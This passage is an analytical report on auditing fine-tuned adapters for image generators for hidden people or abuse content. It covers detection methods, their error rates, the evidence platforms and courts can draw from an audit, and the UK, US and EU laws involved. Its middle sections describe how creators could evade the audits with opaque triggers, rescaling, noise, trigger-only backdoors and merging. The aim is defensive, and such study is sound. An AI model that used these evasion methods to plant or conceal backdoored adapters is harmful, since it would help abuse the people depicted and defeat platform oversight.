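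SCOPE probably still worked after the alteration because it takes the two strongest directions in each layer, regardless of how strong they are or how far they exceed the rest. The alteration narrowed that gap but didn't necessarily change which directions were strongest.

It did raise SCOPE's average discrepancy, from 0.112 to 0.162. Some of that increase may have come from the altered adapters drawing the person less well, since even their own triggers scored 0.153. For the same 29 people on the same base model, using an opaque trigger, which takes no technical knowledge, raised the average from 0.112 to 0.247. That is more than twice the increase caused by the method designed to defeat the search.

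Nobody has reported a test of the two together. The altered adapters all had readable names as triggers, so the 4.0% doesn't apply to an adapter like "Window Light". Qiu and colleagues also never adjusted the alteration in response to SCOPE's results. A real creator could run the search on his own file and upload it only if the search failed. Security researchers usually consider a defence proven only after attackers have had the chance to adapt to it, and a test against one fixed alteration falls well short of that standard.

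### Changing the finished file

A creator can also train the adapter normally and alter its weights afterwards. Africa and colleagues tested their weight fingerprint, which sorts adapters by the leading output direction of each correction, against this tactic. They trained the age detector on unaltered adapters, then used it to score altered ones.

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
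| None | 0.992 |
| All weights multiplied by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Sizes of the changes equalised | 0.992 |
| Stored at 16-bit or 8-bit precision | 0.992 |
| Stored at 4-bit precision | 0.990 |
| Random noise half as large as the weights | 0.989 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

Rescaling cannot change the result, because the fingerprint discards the strength of a correction and keeps only its direction.

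The tolerance for noise is more surprising, but it makes sense if the noise goes into the full correction matrix. Random noise spreads over every direction at once. In a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the strongest direction of the noise has roughly this share of the noise's total size:

$$\frac{\sqrt m + \sqrt n}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

For a 1,280 by 768 matrix, that is about 6%. A rank-16 correction has only 16 directions, so its strongest direction has at least $1/\sqrt{16}$, or 25%, of the total. Even when the noise is as large overall as the correction, the correction's strongest direction is about four times as strong as any direction in the noise.

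Africa and colleagues don't report whether the noisy adapters still generated their subjects properly. If heavy noise ruined the pictures, no creator would use it, and the last rows of the table would matter little in practice. The scores at reduced precision are also useful because innocent creators compress their files to save space, and a detector that failed on compressed files would miss ordinary uploads as well as disguised ones.

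Gaussian probing, which records the adapted network's internal activity on random noise, also withstood rescaling. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled every layer's change to the same size in their SDXL adapters from CivitAI, the method's AUROC went from 0.924 to 0.943, which is best read as no loss. The AUROC of a classifier that used the raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, and its results varied much more across test splits.

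They describe this rescaling as preserving what the adapter does. Multiplying the whole adapter by one number clearly does preserve it, because the user can set the strength back when loading the adapter. But giving every layer the same size also changes the balance between layers, which could alter the pictures. If it does, a creator would find this disguise less attractive than the test assumes.

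These results make both methods look robust, but the fingerprint table leaves out the worst cases. Africa and colleagues found two other evasion techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details to avoid helping evaders. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how much protection remains against a creator who discovers the same techniques.

### Keeping the concept silent without its trigger

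A creator could plant a backdoor so that the adapter looks harmless without its trigger. Africa and colleagues compared their 60 backdoored adapters, which tie apparent age to the phrase "sks person", with 60 adapters that learned apparent age without a backdoor. The fingerprint perfectly sorted the adapters without a backdoor into child, youth and adult, but its average AUROC fell to 0.83 on the backdoored adapters.

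They compare this figure with a chance level of 0.33, which would be right for three-class accuracy. Chance for an AUROC is 0.5, as their own tests with shuffled labels confirm. The fingerprint therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which is respectable but less impressive than the comparison with 0.33 implies.

The loss varied by age class. The AUROC was still 0.96 for children, the class that matters most for child safety, but only 0.68 for youths. These figures measure how well the fingerprint separated ages within the hidden group. They don't show whether a detector trained only on open adapters would recognise hidden ones. A platform would normally have to rely on such a detector, because it has few labelled examples of successful concealment.

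The fingerprint also separated the hidden adapters from the open ones without error, but it may not work as a general detector for concealment. Only one of the two groups was trained with extra harmless pictures, and the classifier could have learned that difference. Ordinary creators use such pictures too, so the same signal could flag many innocent uploads.

In a related test, Africa and colleagues diluted the concept instead of tying it to a trigger, by mixing faces into the training data of unrelated adapters. The fingerprint separated the mixed adapters from the pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up only 5% to 10% of the pictures, and perfectly when they made up half. A creator can't hide a subject just by mixing it into a larger harmless collection, at least if the auditor has trained a classifier for that subject.

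Gaussian probing could be more vulnerable to a concept that stays silent without its trigger, because the probing never supplies one. The rescaling test doesn't address this, since it changes only how large the corrections are, not when they act. Suriyakumar and colleagues claim robustness to rescaling, which they call a representative manipulation, but a concept that stays silent without its trigger seems more representative of what a careful creator would do.

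### What concealment costs the creator

The creator loses nothing by changing the trigger or the overall strength. Spreading the change over many directions apparently ruined four of 29 adapters. Training for silence requires extra pictures and may weaken the concept if overdone. The creator loses the most by changing what the adapter writes into the network, because those output directions turn a generic face into the woman's.

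This last point rests on a simplified model. In practice, many layers work together to produce a picture, so two adapters could conceivably produce the same face through different corrections. The fall to 0.83 shows that training can blur the output side while the concept remains in the file, and the two withheld techniques suggest that there are other ways to do this. "Hardly changeable" fairly summarizes the evidence so far, but nobody has shown that the content is impossible to disguise.

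The evidence that is hardest to change is also the least specific. The fingerprint might survive a new trigger, rescaling and noise, but it would give only a category. SCOPE can supply a prompt and pictures, but it depends on the cue, which the creator can easily replace. The concept test avoids this trade-off because it relies on the photographs. It can point to one person even when the trigger is unrelated, but only if someone has already thought to test for that person.

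A platform could make concealment harder by using several methods, because a change that defeats one doesn't necessarily affect the others. For example, an opaque trigger weakens SCOPE but shouldn't affect the fingerprint, which worked equally well on adapters with randomised captions. The papers don't report testing the same disguised adapter against all the methods, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

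### Several concepts, merged files and combinations

Most of the tests used adapters with one concept each, but a creator could hide a second concept behind an openly advertised one. Yuan and colleagues tested this most directly, with up to three celebrities or cartoon characters in one adapter. Their concept test did about as well on these adapters as on single-concept ones, apart from a slight drop for pairs of celebrities. This is encouraging because the test checks for one suspected concept at a time, and that concept doesn't need to be the adapter's main subject. SCOPE returns only one concept, so it could easily find the advertised one and miss the hidden one.

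Merging, in which a creator adds the weights of two adapters to make one file, raises a similar difficulty. Africa and colleagues analysed this mathematically but did not test it. In their simplest case, where the two adapters' corrections act along entirely separate directions, the leading direction of the merged file comes from whichever correction is stronger after merging. If that is the harmless one, the fingerprint contains no trace of the hidden subject, although the merged adapter may still be able to draw it. Reading several directions per layer would help only if the hidden subject's direction were still among the strongest. This is a practical concern, because the hidden functions in Chen and colleagues' poisoned adapters survived more than five rounds of merging.

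Users can also load several adapters at once, for example one for a style and another for a person. Yuan and colleagues describe this as increasingly common and leave it to future work. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude both merging and combination from the problem they address, and Qiu and colleagues tested only adapters loaded one at a time. A platform that examines each file separately could approve two adapters that produce something harmful only when used together. Testing every pair would be impractical, because 100,000 adapters form about five billion pairs.

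Better tests may close some of these gaps, but cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in some simple kinds of network so that no efficient test can detect them, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes that the trainer controls the randomness in training and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It does not cover adapters for image generators.

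## What can a platform, a rights holder or a court conclude from an audit?

Suppose an auditor finds a prompt that makes the adapter "Window Light" draw the same unfamiliar woman in every picture. The hosting site, the woman or a court might take this as proof of any of four claims: that the adapter can produce her face, that its creator trained it on pictures of her, that he meant it to produce her, or that somebody has used it to do so. An audit of the file is much more useful for judging the first two claims than the last two.

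### Four claims and the evidence for each

A carrier prompt is direct evidence that the adapter can produce the face, as long as the base model doesn't produce the same face from the same prompt. This conclusion applies only to the setup the auditor tested, because another base model or a second adapter may change the result. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue more broadly that whether an adapter counts as harmful depends on how people are likely to use it and on what a platform will tolerate. A site might accept some tendency to produce adult content but no tendency to produce sexual content involving minors.

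The best evidence of what an adapter was trained on is the caption record in an unaltered header, or a near-copy of a training photograph. Category flags are also evidence about training, since the classifiers are trained to predict what kind of pictures an adapter learned from. Yuan and colleagues' concept test gives less direct evidence. It can show that fine-tuning changed how the network denoises pictures of the woman, but training on pictures of her sister might have a similar effect.

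A photographer who claims copyright needs more evidence than the woman does. If the adapter generates new pictures of her, that suggests it learned her face, but it doesn't show whose photographs it learned from. The creator could even have trained it entirely on pictures of her that another model had generated, without using any of the photographer's work.

Nobody can measure a creator's intention in an adapter's weights, and Qiu and colleagues only infer it from what changed the weights most. Evidence from outside the file is usually better, such as a message from the creator giving a customer the trigger, or a paid request the creator accepted.

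The file also contains no record of its use, because downloading or running an adapter doesn't change its weights. To show that someone used the adapter, an investigator needs a service's prompt logs or a picture that still carries its generation settings.

The evidence needed depends on the decision. A site that bans adapters of real people can delete "Window Light" once it knows the adapter draws a particular real woman, regardless of the creator's purpose. A copyright claim is more likely to depend on the training data, and a prosecution on the creator's purpose.

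### A record that somebody else can check

A screenshot is poor evidence because nobody can check how the picture was made. A useful record identifies the adapter by its SHA-256 hash, since an uploader can replace the file behind a listing, and the base model by its version and hash. To let others make each picture again, it also gives the prompt, the random seed that sets the starting noise, the number of denoising steps, the guidance factor, the adapter strength and the software versions. Different graphics cards can produce slightly different pictures from the same settings, so the auditor should keep the originals too. The record should also pair each picture with the one the base model produces from the same prompt and seed without the adapter.

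The record should also include the failures. SCOPE makes about 240 pictures with the adapted model in its final stage. If one generic portrait in 100 looked enough like the woman to convince a reviewer, the chance of finding at least one such picture would be

$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 91\%$$

An auditor who generates many pictures and shows only the best match could "find" almost anyone. To avoid this, the auditor can settle on one prompt and generate a new batch from fresh seeds. If the same face appears in 18 of 20 pictures from the adapted model and in none from the base model, luck is a very unlikely explanation. It would also help if the reviewer had to pick that person's photograph out of several similar ones, without knowing which model made each picture.

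An auditor cannot lawfully generate suspected child sexual abuse material as a test. In these cases, the audit record can therefore hold only the adapter file's hash, the classifier's version, its score, the threshold, and the error rates from tests on known adapters.

### How often a flag is wrong

Yuan and colleagues tested 690 public adapters from CivitAI, pairing each with pictures of its own concept and with unrelated pictures. They report that, for celebrities, 94.74% of the test's flags were correct (precision) and it found 93.10% of the true concepts (recall). With 174 celebrity adapters, those percentages fit 162 correct flags, 12 misses and 9 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

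The precision looks high because half of the pairs in the test were true matches. Somebody who checks many names against many adapters will find far fewer. The formula for rare triggers applies here too, with $\pi$ now standing for the share of pairs that truly match. If that is one in 100, the share of correct celebrity flags is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.931}{0.01 \times 0.931 + 0.99 \times 0.052} \approx 15\%$$

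The same calculation for all four kinds of concept gives:

| Concept | Adapters | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Correct flags if 1 pair in 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 145 | 4 | 2.8% | 26% |
| Celebrities | 174 | 9 | 5.2% | 15% |
| Video games | 192 | 11 | 5.7% | 15% |
| Films | 179 | 15 | 8.4% | 10% |

Because these counts are small, nine false alarms in 174 mean the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. At the lower rate, 28% of the celebrity flags would be correct, compared with 9% at the higher rate.

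If a platform checked an innocent adapter against 1,000 celebrities, it should expect about 52 false flags. Because the test tends to confuse closely related concepts, it might flag an adapter of one actress for a group of actresses who look like her. To keep the expected number of false flags below one, the false-positive rate would have to be under 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

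The same test is much more informative when there is already a reason to suspect a match. Suppose the woman in "Window Light" has seen pictures of herself that she never posed for, and other evidence suggests a 50% chance that this adapter produced them. A flag would raise that probability to about 95%. A platform should therefore give much more weight to a flag that follows a specific complaint than to one from a search through a list of names.

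A second test also helps, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a celebrity flag has a 15% chance of being correct, and a second test with the same error rates also flags the pair. If the errors are independent, the probability rises to about 77%. If both tests confuse the same lookalikes, the second flag adds little evidence.

### What an empty search leaves open

When a search finds nothing, the probability that the adapter hides something falls, but how far it falls depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Suppose one in ten of the adapters that reach a moderator hides a person, the search exposes a share $s$ of those, and it never raises a false alarm. After an empty search the remaining probability is

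$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}$$

The probability is about 1% if $s$ is 90% and about 5% if $s$ is 50%. If the method cannot read adapters for that type of base model, $s$ is zero and the probability stays at 10%, no matter how long the search ran.

Nobody knows $s$ for adapters whose creators tried to hide something, because the few tests of evasion cover only some of the available methods.

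An honest report could therefore state that a particular version of SCOPE found no carrier prompt in three runs, using English words and the two leading directions of each layer. It would not call the adapter "clean". A negative result from a concept test concerns only one person, which makes it narrower but often more useful. If "Window Light" passes the test for a particular woman, the result gives her some reassurance but doesn't cover anyone else.

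### When only the owner has the weights

Most of these methods need the adapter file, but a company that runs its adapter behind a paid web page gives outsiders only pictures.

An outsider can still try prompts. PEZ needs only an example picture, so a studio could run it on a drawing of its character and enter the resulting prompt into the service. As a rough guide, Yuan and colleagues compared their concept test with other methods, one of which used PEZ prompts and a trained image classifier. That method identified 76% of the celebrities that adapters had learned, and wrongly flagged about 13 of every 50 non-matches. If one adapter-celebrity pair in 100 were a true match, only about 3% of such flags would be correct.

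Even that may be optimistic for a real service, because the researchers knew the base model and could control every setting. A company may rewrite prompts, block names or filter pictures, and an outsider usually can't remove the adapter and rerun the same prompt from the same noise. A resemblance could therefore come from the base model, which outsiders may not be able to examine either. A near-copy of an unpublished drawing would still be strong evidence that the drawing was used in training, though not necessarily to train the adapter.

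To learn more, the studio would need the company's cooperation or a court order for the weights and training records. It might have to persuade the court using only the outputs, which are weaker evidence than the weights.

### Laws on intimate images and the tools that make them

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. These rules apply to images, so the person who publishes one is liable whatever prompt produced it, including an undisclosed trigger. Someone who only supplied the adapter seems to fall outside the main offence.

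UK law applies at an earlier stage. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a purported intimate image of an adult, or to ask somebody to create one. These offences also concern images, but since 29 June the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has covered the tools for generating them. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing, including a program or a file, for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years.

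The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the adapter was for making intimate images. A false listing is therefore unlikely to protect the creator of a disguised adapter. If he sent customers the trigger and instructions for making nude pictures, those messages would be part of the circumstances. "Window Light" is a harder case because it learned only an ordinary face. It could still help make intimate images when combined with a pornographic base model, but an audit of the file would not show that this was its purpose. The creator also has a defence if he can prove that he took all reasonable steps to prevent such use without the depicted person's consent.

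The hidden trigger makes more difference for the host. A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was a generator and promptly removed it or disabled access once it knew. A successful disguise therefore leaves responsibility with the uploader alone, at least until an audit or a complaint reveals what the file does. A carrier prompt that reliably produces intimate pictures of a real woman probably gives the host that knowledge, but a celebrity flag with a 15% chance of being right hardly does.

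The Act creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The legislation was still marked as not yet in force in late August 2026. Someone who possesses or supplies a generator will have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it, but the maker cannot use that defence. A hidden trigger could therefore protect an innocent downloader.

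"Cause to suspect" is a lower standard than knowledge. Someone who kept a file after a screening tool flagged it might struggle to argue that they had no cause to suspect it, even if most such flags are wrong. Hosts have the same exemption as for intimate-image generators, which depends on knowledge. A government factsheet on the Act says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

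Both offences have a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This might cover an auditor who holds a suspicious adapter, but the auditor would have to prove that purpose. The defence applies to the generator offence and does not give general permission to create illegal pictures. The Act also lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised testers. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the testing provisions cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child sexual abuse material. They work through regulations and authorisation, so a platform cannot authorise itself.

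In the European Union, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. Authorities have not yet enforced these bans, so it is unclear how they will divide responsibility between the creator of a disguised adapter, its host and its users. The EU's AI Act also has transparency rules for deepfakes, but a moderator could not learn about an undisclosed trigger from a label on a finished picture.

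### Do the weights contain a copy?

A rights holder might argue that the adapter is an unlawful copy of the pictures it was trained on. If that is correct, distributing the adapter could infringe copyright even if nobody typed the trigger.

The High Court in London rejected a version of this argument in November 2025. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. An audit of an adapter could face the same difficulty, because even a near-perfect copy of a photograph does not show where the training took place.

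The remaining claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy". The court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" for this purpose (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). But it held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

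That finding is less helpful to adapter creators than it sounds. Getty had not argued that the model contained copies, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. It argued that the model didn't need to contain any, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. So the court did not have to weigh evidence like that of Wu and colleagues, who recovered about a fifth of the training pictures from fine-tuned models. An adapter trained on thirty drawings could well retain more of each one than a base model trained on billions of pictures retains of any single picture.

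In *GEMA v OpenAI*, also in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result on different evidence. It held that a language model's weights contained reproductions of song lyrics, because simple prompts made the model output them. It held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was not final when the court announced it, and it concerned text, not images. But the court's reasoning suggests that whether a work can be extracted from a model matters more than what the model's weights look like.

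The reference to simple prompts might also matter for a hidden trigger. If an automatic search produced a garbled carrier prompt, a defendant could argue that the picture came from the prompt rather than the adapter. This argument is weak for a prompt in words, which can hold very little information about a picture, and much stronger for an optimised embedding.

An appeal may overturn the Getty ruling. The High Court gave permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software, as Tobitt (2025) reported. The appeal was still pending in May 2026. Even if Getty wins, closed services may not be liable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only with the downloadable version of the model, while the web version runs on weights kept on servers abroad.

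A hidden trigger does not affect whether an adapter contains a copy, but it could affect who is liable for passing one on. The UK claim against an importer or dealer requires that they knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy. A platform that had a plausible listing and had received no complaint could say it had no reason to believe this. It would be much harder for the platform to say so if a studio had sent it the file's hash, a carrier prompt and several near-copies of the studio's drawings.

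### What CivitAI and Hugging Face check

Platforms learn about most problem adapters from uploaders and users. Yuan and colleagues describe CivitAI as relying mainly on information from uploaders, with flags such as "mature content" and "real people" that are loosely defined and easy to avoid. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the site also depends on users or outside organisations to report harmful models.

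CivitAI's online generator uses a form of concept erasure to prevent it from producing child sexual abuse material. This has no effect on an adapter that somebody downloads and runs on their own computer.

CivitAI has a clear rule against adapters of real people, but the listing for "Window Light" gives no sign that the adapter would break it. Hugging Face could have caught exact copies of banned adapters, even renamed ones, with a routine search for known file hashes, though the presence of renamed copies doesn't prove that the site checks nothing.

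Neither platform is publicly known to run SCOPE, the concept test or either of the weight-based screens on its uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect that some organisations may start using Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn, but they name none. Organisations that adopt a detector may also keep it private, since announcing it would give uploaders something to test against.

### Should screening be compulsory?

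The best argument for compulsory screening is that an adapter is very hard to recall, because deleting the listing does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A check before publication can stop a harmful adapter from being distributed, whereas complaints usually come after the harm has occurred.

The law may also discourage voluntary audits. If a host is not liable for a file until it knows what the file contains, any audit could give it knowledge that it must act on. A host that never audits avoids both the cost of auditing and the duty to act. A legal requirement to screen files would remove this advantage and keep platforms that audit from losing users to those that don't.

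The computing time an audit needs depends almost entirely on the method. Yuan and colleagues' test takes about eight minutes for the first concept and 54 seconds for each further one, so checking one adapter against 1,000 names would take about 15 hours. Doing this for all the adapters that CivitAI users trained in one month would keep roughly 18,000 machines busy. A large site could realistically comply with a law that required the weight fingerprint, which takes much less computing time, but not one that required a search for every celebrity.

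Wrongful removal is a more serious objection. The age detector of Africa and colleagues made no confident errors on 627 unrelated adapters, but its true error rate could still be about 0.5%, which would mean some 4,100 wrong flags in a month like that one. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would occupy four or five full-time reviewers, which a large platform could afford. But at that error rate, automatic deletion would remove thousands of innocent uploads, and their creators would find it hard to contest a score.

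Somebody has to decide which capabilities are unacceptable before a classifier can look for them. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that without clear policies and human oversight, automated filtering could drift into censorship. A screen that a government first requires for child abuse material could later cover political satire or nudity in art. They also suggest that the same tool could correct wrong content labels, where a mistake would harm the uploader much less than a deletion would.

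The third objection is that screening drives people elsewhere, as CivitAI's ban did. Offenders who trade abuse models already use less visible places. The UK factsheet describes an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Mandatory screening would probably do little about such exchanges directly. It could still make harmful adapters harder for casual users to find, and hosts could stop exact copies from moving between their sites by sharing the hashes of confirmed files.

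Mandatory screening is therefore much easier to justify when it uses cheap checks that lead to human review than when it removes files automatically. A rule could also require uploaders to list every trigger and provide a few sample pictures. Suppose an audit of "Window Light" then found an unlisted prompt that produced the same woman every time. The creator might have an innocent explanation, so the platform could ask him about the prompt before deciding whether to publish the file.
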